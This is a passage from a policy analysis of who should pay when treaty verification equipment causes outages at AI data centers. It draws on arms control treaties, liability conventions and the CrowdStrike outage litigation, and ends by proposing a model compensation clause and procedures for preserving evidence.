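Two rules in Section XVI help the host understand what the verifier has installed. Under paragraph 25, before work begins, the head of the monitoring team must give the host the installation drawings and the manuals for installing, operating and maintaining the equipment, and discuss them with the host. Under paragraph 33, the host's escorts may watch the equipment during installation, testing, operation and maintenance.

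These documents would save investigators a lot of time after an outage. They might show, for example, what a tap should do when it loses power. The host's rights are weaker than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a START host can watch a test that the verifier chooses to run but has no right under the protocol to demand one.

Paragraph 33 also forbids the host to interfere with installed equipment or restrict the monitors' access to it, with no exception for emergencies. This was tolerable at a missile plant because the monitors were nearby and could repair a stuck barrier. A data center might have no resident monitors. If its gateway failed at night, a technician could restore service by connecting a cable around it, but that would break such a rule. By Cankaya's revenue estimate, waiting for the monitors could cost a data center with 200,000 GPUs about $3 million an hour.

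An AI treaty that borrowed paragraph 33 should therefore let the operator bypass a failed device under stated conditions, such as notifying the verifier immediately and recording the work on camera. Otherwise, the rule against touching the device might cause much of the loss, and the two sides would argue about that as well.

### The duty not to disrupt the plant

Paragraph 6 of Section VI is the closest the protocol comes to a standard of care. Except as the protocol provides, inspectors and monitors must not interfere with activities at the site and "shall not hamper or delay the operation of a facility". They must also not do anything that affects its safe operation.

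This wording is stricter than the equivalent rules for nuclear and chemical inspectors because it has no qualifier such as "undue" or "unnecessarily". However, the Article-by-Article Analysis allows any interference that the agreed procedures make necessary. That would include stopping a truck to measure it, but not leaving it at a broken barrier for six hours.

This paragraph does not mention compensation, but a host could still use it to claim damages under general international law. The host would have to show that the monitors delayed the plant's operations outside the agreed procedures, but arguably not that they were careless, since the paragraph prohibits the delay itself.

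This argument's weak point is that paragraph 6 applies to "inspectors and monitors", who are people. If a tap fails while no monitor is attending it, the verifier could say that no monitor did anything. The host would answer that the verifier has the right to operate and maintain the monitoring system and is therefore responsible for its failures. The host's reading seems more sensible, especially for a system that runs unattended most of the time. A drafter could remove the doubt by adding a few words to extend the duty to equipment.

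Under paragraph 9, if monitors break the rules, the host's escorts may inform the head of the monitoring team, who must take steps to prevent a repetition. If this doesn't settle the matter at the site, the escorts may put a statement in the official report, and the head of the team may add a response. Paragraph 10 gives the monitoring team the same right to complain about the escorts.

For permanent monitoring, the team leader delivers a report within three days after the end of each month, and both sides sign it and keep a copy. Such reports would give a host's complaint an official place and date, which the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection reports do not clearly offer. If the signed reports contained no complaint, it would also be harder for a host to claim months later that a tap had been causing trouble.

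The reports have serious limits as evidence of an outage, however. If a data center failed on the second day of a month, the report might not arrive until a month later, after the operator had repaired the network. The signatures would prove that each side made its statement, but not which statement was true. The complaint procedure applies to people who break the rules, so it might not cover a device that failed by itself. The host could use its separate right to add written comments to the report.

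START's rule on measurements is more promising. Paragraph 19 of Section VI requires one person from each side to sign every recorded measurement immediately. If technicians measured the strength of the light on each fiber before and after installing a passive tap, and both sides signed the readings in this way, it would be much easier to settle a later dispute about whether the tap or an aging laser had dimmed the link.

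In one place, the protocol does decide who bears the risk of equipment failure. The host sometimes chooses how to show inspectors that a container has no missile in it. If the inspectors' equipment for that procedure does not work, and the host is not at fault, paragraph 26 of Section VI lets the host refuse to choose another procedure. The verifier can therefore lose information when its own equipment fails. A data center operator would need money, which a rule of this kind would not provide.

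### What the verifier has to pay for

Paragraph 32 of Section XVI is the only provision in START's rules on permanent monitoring that mentions compensation. The verifier may not do anything to the host's structures without the host's consent. If the two sides agree to rebuild or demolish a structure, the verifier must provide "the necessary compensation".

The duty to compensate in paragraph 32 covers planned changes. Under a rule like this, a data center operator that had to knock down a wall to make room for monitoring equipment could expect payment. An outage would not be covered, because nobody agrees to one in advance. Even if a tap started a fire that destroyed a wall, the duty would not apply, because the two sides had not agreed to demolish the wall. The host might claim that the verifier had acted on its structure without consent, but the host would again have to rely on general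 international law for payment.

Under another paragraph, if the host changes the plant's perimeter after work on the monitoring system has begun, it must pay to move the equipment, and the two sides must arrange the work so that monitoring continues. Together, these rules make the verifier pay for changes that monitoring requires and the host pay for changes it makes for its own reasons. This divides construction costs fairly, but it doesn't work for accidents, since neither side chooses them.

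According to the US State Department's *Annex 14 Settlement of Accounts* (2002), each government sends the other a list every three months of the goods and services it has provided, such as fuel, lodging and electricity. They compare the lists by category. If both sides have provided roughly the same amount and quality in a category, neither pays. Otherwise, the side that spent more bills the other for the difference.

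The recipient of a bill has 30 days to pay it and seven days to give notice of a dispute. Annex 14 has no procedure for settling disputes, and interest accrues only on undisputed bills still unpaid after 180 days. A government could therefore delay payment indefinitely by disputing the amount, which was probably acceptable when the bills were for hotel rooms and diesel fuel.

None of Annex 14's categories covers damage, or even the compensation for rebuilt structures. The sums involved were also small. The annex sets a standard price of $15,000 for some of the flights that carried monitors between their point of arrival and a plant. Cankaya estimates that an outage at a large data center would cost $78 million a day, which is the price of 5,200 of these flights.

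### Leaving damage to a joint commission

Neither START nor its inspection protocol contains a general damage clause. A host with a claim could raise it through diplomats or in the joint commission. The commission could help the two sides reach agreement but could not rule on the claim, so the verifier could refuse to agree.

A US Department of Defense list of the commission's agreements, numbered from 3 to 55, includes titles on details such as the weight of supplies, flight routes and changes to monitoring equipment. One deals with monitoring at Votkinsk, where an X-ray scanner had earlier caused a dispute. No title mentions damage or liability, which suggests that the governments never agreed on a general procedure for damage claims. Monitoring may still have caused damage, since the governments could have settled a small claim quietly.

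The two sides agreed on Annex 14 through this commission in 1995, more than three years after they signed the treaty, so a commission can add payment rules later. But the commission can change the protocol without a formal amendment only if the change does not affect substantive rights or obligations. Annex 14 mostly organized payments that one side already owed. A new duty to pay for outages would be a substantive obligation and would probably need a formal amendment. Countries that want such a duty in an AI treaty should put it in the original text.

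The related treaties took much the same approach:

- **The INF Treaty** of 1987, which eliminated the two countries' ground-launched missiles of shorter and intermediate range, introduced permanent monitoring at missile plants before START did. It has no general article on damage, and sends questions about compliance to a Special Verification Commission.
- **New START**, the 2010 successor that Russia suspended in 2023, has no such article either. It established a Bilateral Consultative Commission. The risk of damage was also lower, because New START dropped the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US research group, noted.
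- **The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty** allowed a verifier to place sensing cables in the ground near the other country's nuclear test explosion. It also relied on a joint commission, and does not appear to contain a general duty to pay for damage.

The rules on immunity also favor prevention over payment. The Article-by-Article Analysis describes START's immunities for inspectors and monitors as nearly identical to those in the INF Treaty. Monitors have much of the legal protection of diplomats. If a host believes they have abused it, the two governments consult. If they find an abuse, the verifier must prevent another one, but the host gets no compensation.

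An operator that could not sue the monitors might sue the foreign government that sent them. States usually have immunity in each other's courts, but many countries make an exception for some kinds of damage on their own territory. The exception often covers only physical damage, so an operator whose chips sat idle but undamaged for two days might be unable to sue.

### The Open Skies liability article

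The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed its members, more than 30 countries in North America, Europe and Asia, to fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras and other sensors over one another's territory. Article XII makes each member "liable to pay compensation for damage" that it causes to other members, or to their people, companies or property, while carrying out the treaty.

There were two good reasons for the treaty to be explicit about damage. An observation plane can crash into the house of someone uninvolved in arms control. Some members were also likely to fly over others much more often than they were flown over, so members could not count on damage evening out. Both reasons apply to a data center treaty, where a failed tap could harm a private company in a country that monitors few facilities abroad.

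Article XII would help a data center operator in two ways. It explicitly protects companies, so a verifier could not argue that it owed compensation only for damage to government property. It also states a duty to pay, which the IAEA's standard agreement does not.

But Article XII requires payment "in accordance with international law and practice", so the two sides could still dispute whether the host has to show that the verifier broke a rule. The host has a better argument here than under the IAEA agreement, because the article itself makes the verifier liable.

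The member state must also have caused the damage. If a criminal group broke into a tap's firmware and shut down a data center, the verifier would deny causing the outage. The host would have to argue that the verifier caused it by installing a device that criminals could break into.

Article XII has no cap, deadline or procedure for proving a claim, and it does not explicitly mention lost income. It creates a duty between states, so a company would need its government to bring the claim. The article is a good starting point for a damage rule, but it would need more provisions to cover outage claims.

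### Why reciprocity may not be enough

The Soviet Union and the United States could leave damage to negotiation partly because each was both a host and a verifier. If American monitors damaged a Soviet plant, the Soviet government could raise the matter knowing that its own monitors might cause similar damage in Utah. Neither side had much reason to refuse a fair claim or invent a false one if the other could soon do the same.

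START's cost rules support this explanation. According to the Article-by-Article Analysis, the host pays for visiting inspectors' food, lodging and transport because the two governments expected these costs to be roughly equal. The verifier pays for almost everything in permanent monitoring because it might cost one side more than the other. The negotiators thus wrote an explicit payment rule where they did not expect reciprocity to balance the costs, and the same reasoning would favor an explicit rule for data center outages.

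The missile plants also served the governments that had signed the treaty. A private contractor ran the Promontory plant but built missiles there for the US government, which could cover the cost of a delay through its contract. A commercial data center may have thousands of customers, and the government that signed an AI treaty might be only one of them or not a customer at all.

Even if two countries had similar data centers, their losses might take a long time to balance. Suppose each country has ten monitored facilities, each with a 1% chance per year of a one-day outage caused by monitoring equipment. At $78 million per outage, each country would lose an average of $7.8 million a year, and the two amounts would cancel out. But each country would have such an outage only about once a decade. One might easily suffer two before the other had any, and its government would have to explain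 why it was getting nothing in return.

If one country had ten such facilities and the other had only one, their losses would not even out over time. The first would lose an average of $7.8 million a year and the second $780,000, so the second would have a strong interest in a treaty with no damage clause.

Operators would also go uncompensated if the losses in the two countries balanced. Suppose one company in each country lost $78 million. If the governments applied the method of Annex 14, the two amounts would cancel out and neither government would pay. That would be fair to the governments, but each company would still be out $78 million and would have good reason to oppose the treaty or press its government to remove the taps.

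A host government without a way to claim compensation might do that anyway. If the joint commission is deadlocked and no tribunal can hear the claim, the host's best remaining leverage is the monitoring equipment. It could impound the taps, or refuse to approve new ones until the verifier pays. A host might do this out of honest frustration, or it might use the alleged damage as an excuse that would be hard to disprove.

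## Writing the liability rule

A treaty can give a host less reason to use the monitoring equipment as leverage by settling five points in advance: who pays, whether the claimant must prove fault, which losses count, what limits apply to the size and timing of claims, and who can bring a claim and where. Leaving these points vague is expensive even when everyone agrees on the cause, as a worldwide computer outage showed in 2024.

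### When nobody disputes the cause

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of a cyberattack. On July 19, 2024, it sent customers an update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. Gizmodo cites an estimate that the crash cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike attributes the crashes to the update in *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in its annual report of March 2026.

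Falcon resembles treaty equipment in two important ways. It was on the customers' machines to observe, and an outside party controlled its updates.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and blamed CrowdStrike for a $500 million loss. A lawyer for CrowdStrike put the company's liability at less than $10 million, as Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported. The two sides agreed on what had failed. Much of the gap between their figures came from their 2022 contract, which limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost business), according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

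Delta therefore had to argue that CrowdStrike had done worse than make an ordinary mistake. It sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let it try to prove gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). The judge also allowed a computer trespass claim, based on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike had installed an unauthorized back door.

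But Ellerbe threw out Delta's strict product liability claim, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta would not have had to prove carelessness under that claim. According to the article, the ruling also implied that the contract would still cap any damages.

In March 2026, almost 20 months after the crash, CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still gathering evidence. By then it had recorded about $178 million in expenses related to the crash, after insurance. It described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial. If a treaty is vague, two governments could have the same dispute, probably without a judge to resolve it.

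### Who pays

The verifier is the obvious choice to bear liability. It selects the device, insists on where it goes, and gets the information. If it also has to pay for outages, it has a direct reason to test its gateways properly. This would be politically difficult because a government would have to ask its legislature for money to compensate a rival's AI company, perhaps one that it considers a military threat.

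The treaty would also have to define "verifier" carefully. Suppose one country designs a tap, another country's contractor installs it, and both read the data. After an outage, each could blame the other. The 1972 Space Liability Convention, which covers damage from satellites and rockets, handles this problem well. It defines a "launching state" as any state that launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and they divide the cost later.

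An AI treaty could easily need this rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. A technical body would coordinate verification, but the agreement would also support independent checks by the two governments. A Chinese data center might therefore have a device from the technical body and another from the US government on the same cable.

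If an international body installs the equipment, making that body pay would keep the dispute from becoming one between two governments, but its budget might be far too small. The OPCW spends about €80 million a year, and by Cankaya's estimate a single day's outage at a large data center would cost $78 million. The Space Liability Convention deals with this by making an organization's member states liable too. The claimant must first seek payment from the organization, but can turn to the members if it hasn't paid an established debt within six months.

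A drafter could instead leave the operator to sue the manufacturer, which has no immunity and knows the device best. Delta's case against CrowdStrike makes this option look unattractive. Delta at least had a contract with its supplier, but a data center operator might not have one with the maker of a treaty tap, and many courts do not award lost income without one. Manufacturers might also refuse to build gateways if one firmware bug could bankrupt them.

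Nuclear law avoids the supplier problem by "channeling" liability to one party. The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* supplements treaties under which victims claim from the operator of the nuclear plant, whichever supplier made the faulty part. An AI treaty could do the same, but it would have to channel claims to the verifier, because the data center operator is the victim. The verifier could then recover from the manufacturer under their purchase contract.

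The last candidate is a fund that all the treaty's members pay into. It could compensate an operator without anyone admitting blame, but it would weaken the incentive to prevent outages. In a fund with 20 members contributing equally, a verifier that sent out a bad update would bear only 5% of the cost. A fund makes more sense for attacks by outsiders. If the verifier had to pay for those, a third state could hack a tap to stop a data center in one rival country and make another rival pay for the damage.

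### Fault or causation alone

The Space Liability Convention uses both standards. If a satellite damages something on the ground or an aircraft in flight, the launching state is "absolutely liable", which amounts to strict liability. If it damages another country's satellite in space, the launching state is liable only if it was at fault. The usual explanation is that everyone who operates in space accepts some of its risks, while people on the ground do not.

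A private data center operator is closer to the person with the damaged roof. Its government signed the treaty, and the operator probably had little choice about the tap. This favors strict liability for outages. The fault standard fits the opposite case, in which a surge in the data center's power supply destroys the verifier's cameras, because the verifier chose to put its equipment there and can buy surge protection.

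Strict liability also reduces what the verifier must disclose. To decide whether a verifier was careless, a tribunal would need the verifier's design documents, test results and perhaps source code, which could show a host how the device detects cheating and how to defeat it. Under strict liability, the tribunal only has to know that the gateway stopped forwarding packets and that the outage followed.

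However, strict liability makes a false claim more valuable. A host that stages an outage needs only a plausible link to the tap and doesn't have to show that the tap was badly engineered. A verifier might also respond by withdrawing gateways and relying on passive splitters, which can't cause much damage but miss some ways of smuggling data. Fault-based liability avoids both problems but leaves operators with the loss whenever a carefully built device fails, as some inevitably will.

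The Space Liability Convention partly addresses the problem of false claims. A launching state escapes absolute liability to the extent that it proves the claimant state, or the people it represents, caused the damage deliberately or by gross negligence. A verifier could use the same defense against a staged outage. The defense would be hard to prove because the host controls the building, but this still seems better than requiring every honest operator to prove that the verifier was careless.

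Strict liability alone does not guarantee prompt payment. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada had a strong legal position and claimed about C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, without accepting liability.

### Which losses count

A treaty that copied the Space Liability Convention's definition of damage would probably leave most outages uncompensated. That definition covers death, injury and loss of or damage to property, but probably not losses from chips sitting idle.

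The nuclear convention goes further and includes economic loss that follows from an injury or damaged property, to the extent that the law of the competent court allows. It also includes other economic loss if that court's general law on civil liability permits it. With this wording, recovery would depend on which country's court hears the claim. Two operators might lose the same income to the same bad update, and only one could recover it.

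The treaty should therefore list the losses that can be compensated. Repairs and the cost of restarting the servers are easy to justify. Lost income is harder to justify because an operator can exaggerate it, but excluding it would make the rule almost pointless for most outages. Compensation should be net of any savings. Delta, for example, reported $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs but $50 million in fuel savings, according to Gizmodo.

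Training needs a separate rule because a model in training earns nothing yet, so in an outage the operator loses time and computing power rather than sales. Operators save copies of a model as training proceeds, and after a crash they restart from the latest copy. The treaty could require compensation for the computing work done since that copy, at an agreed price per chip-hour, and for the hours the chips were down. Claims that a company lost its lead over a competitor because of a two-week delay call for more caution. Such a loss could be real and enormous, but no tribunal could measure it confidently, and the verifier's government might regard the delay as a benefit.

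Compensation should not cover losses that the operator could have avoided. CRN reported that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and its refusal of their help. A verifier would make the same argument about an operator that left its backup link off. But the operator can only be expected to use a backup or bypass the device if the treaty allows it, so the damage rule has to match the rules on touching the equipment.

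Customers are the most difficult group because a data center may serve thousands of businesses, whose combined losses could be many times the operator's. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike over disrupted flights, but a federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because federal airline law overrides such claims. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons. The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

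That dismissal depended on a law specific to airlines, so it is weak evidence of what a data center's customers could recover. A drafter should specify which losses customers can recover rather than rely on national law to settle it. It seems reasonable to exclude customers' lost income, since they can buy service from several data centers or insure themselves. Excluding physical injuries would be much harder to defend if an outage disabled a hospital's software and patients were hurt.

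### Caps and deadlines

Without a cap, a verifier could owe more than any finance ministry would accept in advance. If a bad update stopped ten large data centers for three days, the lost revenue alone would be about $2.3 billion at Cankaya's rate. A cap makes the risk finite and easier to insure, but it leaves the operator to bear any loss above the cap. If Delta's contract caps its recovery at $10 million, for example, Delta will get back at most 2% of what it says it lost.

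A cap on liability must not cover sabotage. If it did, a government that wanted to delay a rival's AI project by a week could break the data center, pay the maximum and decide the delay was worth the money. An exception for deliberate harm is easy to write, even if intent is hard to prove.

An exception for gross negligence is more troublesome, because the whole case can become an argument over what that term means. Delta's allegations against CrowdStrike suggest a better approach. Delta says CrowdStrike sent out the update without even minimal testing and without releasing it in stages. Judge Ellerbe, in a passage quoted by AirlineGeeks, relied on the allegation that a test on one computer would have caught the error. A treaty could require specific tests before each update and lift the cap if the verifier skipped one, since whether the verifier ran a test is a yes-or-no question.

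The rule could also require the verifier to update a few devices at a time. In a large data center with nearly 800 units of 256 GPUs each, a bad update to every unit's gateways would cost the operator $78 million a day. If the verifier first updated the gateways of only eight units, a bad update would cost around $800,000 a day.

The 1999 Montreal Convention on air travel offers a compromise between caps and fault. Up to a fixed amount per passenger, an airline is liable for death or injury in an accident regardless of fault. Above that amount, the airline can avoid paying more by proving that it wasn't negligent. A similar rule for data centers would settle small claims quickly and limit disputes about negligence to large ones. However, the verifier would have to open its engineering records to defend itself against a large claim, which strict liability was supposed to avoid. It would reveal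 less if it only had to show that its equipment had passed a list of required tests.

Deadlines involve a similar trade-off. Under the Space Liability Convention, a state normally has a year to claim from the date of the damage or the identification of the launching state. A year gives an operator time to add up its losses, but the verifier needs to know about the outage much sooner because devices may overwrite their logs within days. A drafter could require a brief notice almost immediately and a full claim later. The first notice should not have to name a cause, because an operator that had to blame the tap within three days or lose its rights would do so even without evidence.

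### When an operator has no court

Suppose an inspector sent by an international body misconfigures a gateway and causes an outage at a private data center. Immunity blocks a lawsuit against the body or the inspector. The operator asks its own government to pay, but the government replies that the inspector was not its employee, so the operator may have a valid claim that no court will hear.

Australia's law on chemical weapons inspections leaves a gap of this kind. Section 70 of the *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, in the version in force in June 2014, is titled "Compensation for damage to electronic equipment". The owner gets compensation if someone using inspection or search powers damages equipment at the site by operating it without enough care, or if someone chose the equipment's operator carelessly. The amount can depend on whether the site's staff gave appropriate warnings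 or guidance.

Section 70 covers Australian inspectors and, as worded, OPCW inspectors who operate a site's equipment under the same powers. But section 103 provides that nothing in the Act makes Australia liable for what the OPCW or its inspectors do when implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia. Section 70 does not name another payer, so if an OPCW inspector broke a machine, its owner would apparently be entitled to compensation without anyone being specifically required to pay it.

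Section 70 is weaker still for monitoring equipment. The powers it lists involve operating equipment already at the site, and it does not mention the separate power to install monitoring instruments. A data center version of the Act would provide compensation if an Australian inspector crashed a server by typing the wrong command, but not if a badly installed tap crashed it.

A verifier could close the gap by waiving its immunity for outage claims. This would be simple for the operator, especially if it could sue at home. Verifiers would be reluctant, since few governments would trust a rival's courts with a case that the rival's leaders had already commented on. The nuclear convention gives jurisdiction to the courts of the country where the accident happens, and other members must normally recognize those courts' judgments. This works tolerably among countries that trust one another's judges.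 A waiver limited to claims before a neutral tribunal is more realistic for rivals.

The Space Liability Convention is a poor model here. The claimant's government can bring the claim without first going to court, and either side can ask for a three-member claims commission if a year of talks doesn't settle the claim. But the commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound by it. A private victim can instead sue in the launching state's courts, if that state's law allows it.

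### Letting the host pay first

The other solution is for the host state to pay its own operator and then recover the money from the verifier. The United States adopted a version of this for chemical weapons inspections. Under 22 U.S.C. § 6713, a company can sue the US government in federal court for harm done by OPCW inspectors, and the government cannot plead sovereign immunity.

The statute lets a company bring a tort claim, meaning a civil claim for wrongful harm, in a federal district court. If an inspector takes its property, the company can demand just compensation, usually from the Court of Federal Claims, because the law treats the inspector's action as an action by the United States for a public purpose. The company must give a year's notice before filing a compensation claim, and during that year the government must seek redress through diplomacy or other means.

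Under the rule on proof, a company bringing a property claim first has to present a basic case that an inspector disclosed or took its proprietary information without authorization. The government then has to disprove it. This would help a company whose model weights had leaked, but probably not one that had suffered an outage, because an outage involves no proprietary information and a court would normally treat it as a tort. The operator would have to prove its tort claim in the ordinary way, even though the best evidence would be inside a device it might not be allowed to open.

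The statute, like START's rule against hampering a plant, covers the acts and omissions of people. An AI version should explicitly mention equipment so that it also covers harm caused by a broken device.

The rules on recovering the money are harsh. If a court holds the United States liable for an inspector's conduct, the law imposes sanctions on that inspector for at least ten years, including steps to block assets. The sanctions can end early if the inspector pays full compensation. The Attorney General can also sue the inspector's home country if the inspector acted at its direction and it refuses to reimburse the United States. Foreign governments face separate sanctions if they knowingly helped inspectors leak confidential business information.

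The sanctions on inspectors apply to any tort for which a court holds the United States liable. They could therefore punish an honest technician who unplugged the wrong cable as well as someone who sells trade secrets, for whom punishment may make sense. Copying these sanctions into the national laws implementing an AI treaty would make it difficult to hire competent inspectors, and the other side would surely pass the same law.

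NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement covers troops stationed in other members' countries, and Article VIII deals with the damage they do. If a soldier on duty drives a truck into a shop, the shopkeeper claims from the host state without having to sue the foreign army. The host handles the claim as if its own army had caused the damage. Where one foreign force alone is responsible, its government then repays the host 75% of the cost, and the host bears the other 25%.

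Under this rule, if a one-day outage cost $78 million, the host state would pay the operator the full amount and recover $58.5 million. The host would bear the remaining $19.5 million, so it would have some reason to examine the claim before paying.

This safeguard works only if the host and the victim are separate. Suppose the host government owns the data center and invents the claim. It pays $78 million to itself and receives $58.5 million from the verifier. Even if a private operator owns the data center, the country as a whole still gains that $58.5 million. NATO members can accept this risk because they are allies and the claims are mostly modest. Between rivals, a neutral panel should decide whether the equipment caused the outage before the verifier owes anything. If the panel rejects the claim, the verifier reimburses nothing, so the host government gains nothing by paying itself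 and loses whatever it paid a private operator.

The process also has to work for small companies. Scher and colleagues would prohibit groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. An operator with 32 GPUs might earn $12,500 a day at Cankaya's rate. It could never afford an international arbitration, so a quick payment from its own government may be its only useful remedy.

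### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative clause combines strict liability with a cap, payment by the host first, and a neutral panel. It leaves attacks by outsiders to a separate fund.

> 1. If monitoring equipment, or a person who installs or services it, causes an outage or physical damage at a monitored data center, the host state shall pay the operator's covered loss within 90 days of receiving a documented claim. The verifier shall repay three quarters of that amount within 90 days after the claims panel finds that the equipment or person caused the loss.
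>
> 2. The verifier owes this repayment without proof of fault, up to the limit in the facility agreement. The limit does not apply if the verifier intended the harm, installed hardware or software that differed from the approved version, or skipped a required test.
>
> 3. Covered loss means repair costs, restart costs, lost computing work and the operator's lost income, minus any costs the operator saved. It excludes customers' lost income and any loss that the operator could have avoided by using a permitted backup or bypass. Anyone the outage physically injures may claim on the same terms as the operator.
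>
> 4. The verifier owes nothing for any part of a loss that it proves the host state or operator caused deliberately, or by using the equipment outside its agreed limits. If an outsider attacked the equipment, the shared fund shall repay the host state in the verifier's place.
>
> 5. The host state shall notify the verifier within three days of an outage for which it may seek repayment. The notice need not identify a cause. The operator shall submit its claim within one year, and both sides shall keep all relevant records until the claim is closed.
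>
> 6. The host state and the verifier shall each appoint one member of the claims panel, and those two shall choose the chair. If they do not agree within 30 days, the President of the International Court of Justice shall choose. The panel's decisions bind both sides, and neither may plead immunity before it. If the host state does not pay on time, the operator may claim the verifier's share directly from the panel.
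>
> 7. The verifier may sue the equipment's manufacturer, but the operator may not.

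## Collecting evidence before and after an outage

Under the illustrative clause, a claims panel decides whether monitoring equipment caused a loss, but it can use only the records that someone kept, and missing fault records can't be created after an outage. Because such records were missing, investigators never learned why some power plants had disconnected before the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

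In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that an AI treaty needs an agreed procedure for escalating an investigation until it ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The paper does not set out that procedure, but investigators of power failures and plane crashes have already worked out much of it.

### Before installation

The host should start by giving the verifier a record of the facility's outages and hardware failures over the past two years, or since it opened. Without this record, nobody can tell whether the facility fails more often once the monitoring equipment is in place. The host has a reason to leave failures out, because a cleaner history makes the equipment look more responsible for later ones. Repair tickets and orders for spare parts would probably reveal the omission. The verifier can also roughly check the record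 against the earlier estimate of 96 unexpected hardware failures a day among 200,000 GPUs. If a facility of that size reports five a day, either its hardware is unusually reliable or the host is leaving failures out.

Engineers from both sides should test devices identical to the ones they will install. They should cut the power, overload the device, heat it, send it malformed packets and interrupt a firmware update, and record how it responds each time. The engineers should pick the test devices at random from the production batch, because the manufacturer might otherwise supply unusually good ones. If someone later installs a different version, its serial number or firmware hash will not match the test record. Laboratory traffic is more regular than real traffic, so some faults will appear only in the first weeks of use.

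The two sides should then store several devices from the same batch as reference units, under both sides' seals. They might keep six, with the host, the verifier and a laboratory in a third country holding two each. After an outage, investigators can compare the suspect device with one that nobody has had a chance to alter.

Reference units become less useful if they differ from the devices in service. A unit stored for three years has old firmware and a laser without the wear of use. One unit of each pair should therefore run continuously under an artificial load and receive every update on the same day as the installed devices. A mismatch in firmware hashes would reveal a missed update.

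During installation, technicians should photograph every connection and log its ports, the cable's serial number and the signal strength before and after. Both sides should sign each reading, as START required for measurements. The likely failure is that a technician moves a cable a year later and tells nobody. This may show up as a brief loss of the link with no matching work order, or as a signal that weakens overnight, whereas an aging laser's signal usually weakens over months.

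The last precaution is to install the equipment in stages, so that investigators can compare the parts of the facility with and without it. Suppose the two sides draw lots to decide which half of a 200,000-GPU data center gets gateways first. At 96 failures a day, they would expect 2,880 in a month, or 1,440 in each half. By chance alone, the two halves would typically differ by about √2,880, or 54. If the gateways raised the failure rate in their half by 10%, the gap would be about 144, which is hard to attribute to chance. A 2% increase would add only about 29 failures, too few to distinguish from chance.

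Drawing lots matters because a host that chose the units itself could put the gateways on its oldest racks. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so one bad batch of cables could produce a misleading gap between units with and without gateways. Staged installation detects common, small faults, but a month of comparison will almost certainly miss a gateway design that takes down a whole building once in five years.

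A permanent comparison group would produce better evidence but leave a gap in the treaty's monitoring. Even 1% of this facility would be 2,000 GPUs, far above the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored groups of chips. The comparison group would need some other check, such as resident inspectors or current sensors outside the data path. If the verifier can't accept a substitute check, the comparison has to end after a month or two.

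### During operation

Once the equipment is running, recorders should measure the power and network traffic on both sides of each gateway. They only need to count packets and note whether the link is up, so they don't have to store the host's data. Each recorder needs its own battery. For traffic in the direction that failed, the records would point investigators to different places:

| Packets entering the gateway | Packets leaving it | Power supply to the gateway | Where to look first |
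|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Stop | Normal | The gateway |
| Continue | Stop | Fails first | The power supply |
| Stop | Stop | Normal | The network before the gateway |
| Continue | Continue | Normal | The network after the gateway |

These are only starting points. A gateway can stop because the operator sent it more traffic than its specification allows, and the packet count would show that too.

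The recorders also need synchronized clocks. The host and the verifier could each supply a clock and log the difference between them every minute. If one clock drifts or someone resets it, the difference will change. If both clocks rely on the same satellite signal, interference could shift them together, so at least one should be able to keep accurate time on its own for several days.

The need for a precise timeline conflicts with how some monitoring designs protect the host's secrets. The network taps in Cankaya's system send no timestamps, because a device could hide stolen information in the last digits. The host and verifier instead record when each hash arrives, but equipment along the way may release the hashes in batches or at random times, so the arrival times cannot establish a precise timeline. A separate recorder could keep exact times in a log that stays inside the building.

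Two copies of each log should stay inside the facility, one of them in a cabinet that the verifier has sealed. Every minute, the recorder should sign a hash of the latest entries and send it to both sides. The hash reveals nothing useful about the entries, but if anyone changes a log later, the log will no longer match the hash.

Records are most likely to be missing because a disk filled up or a software license expired, the recorder stopped, and nobody noticed for months because nobody was reading the logs. Once a month, the two sides should pick a random hour and ask for its records, so that they can find missing logs before an outage.

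Cankaya suggests agreeing on a maximum fault rate for monitoring devices and investigating any device that exceeds it, because a device could leak information through deliberate failures, as an operator could. The limit would also help a host that isn't worried about spying, since a gateway that repeatedly drops its link for a second may be about to fail completely.

### The first hours after an outage

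After an outage, the operator has to keep the building cool, put out any fire and restore services that people's lives depend on, even if this destroys evidence. It may also need to bypass the gateway. Technicians should film this work and say aloud what they are doing, since they will not have time to fill in forms.

The worst common mistake is restarting the device. This may restore service, but it can erase the device's working memory. A restart also resets the uptime counter to zero, which shows that it happened. If the operator can use a backup route, it should leave the suspect device powered and disconnect only its data cables. The manufacturer should include a port that copies the memory to a sealed drive, so that investigators can then move the device without losing that evidence.

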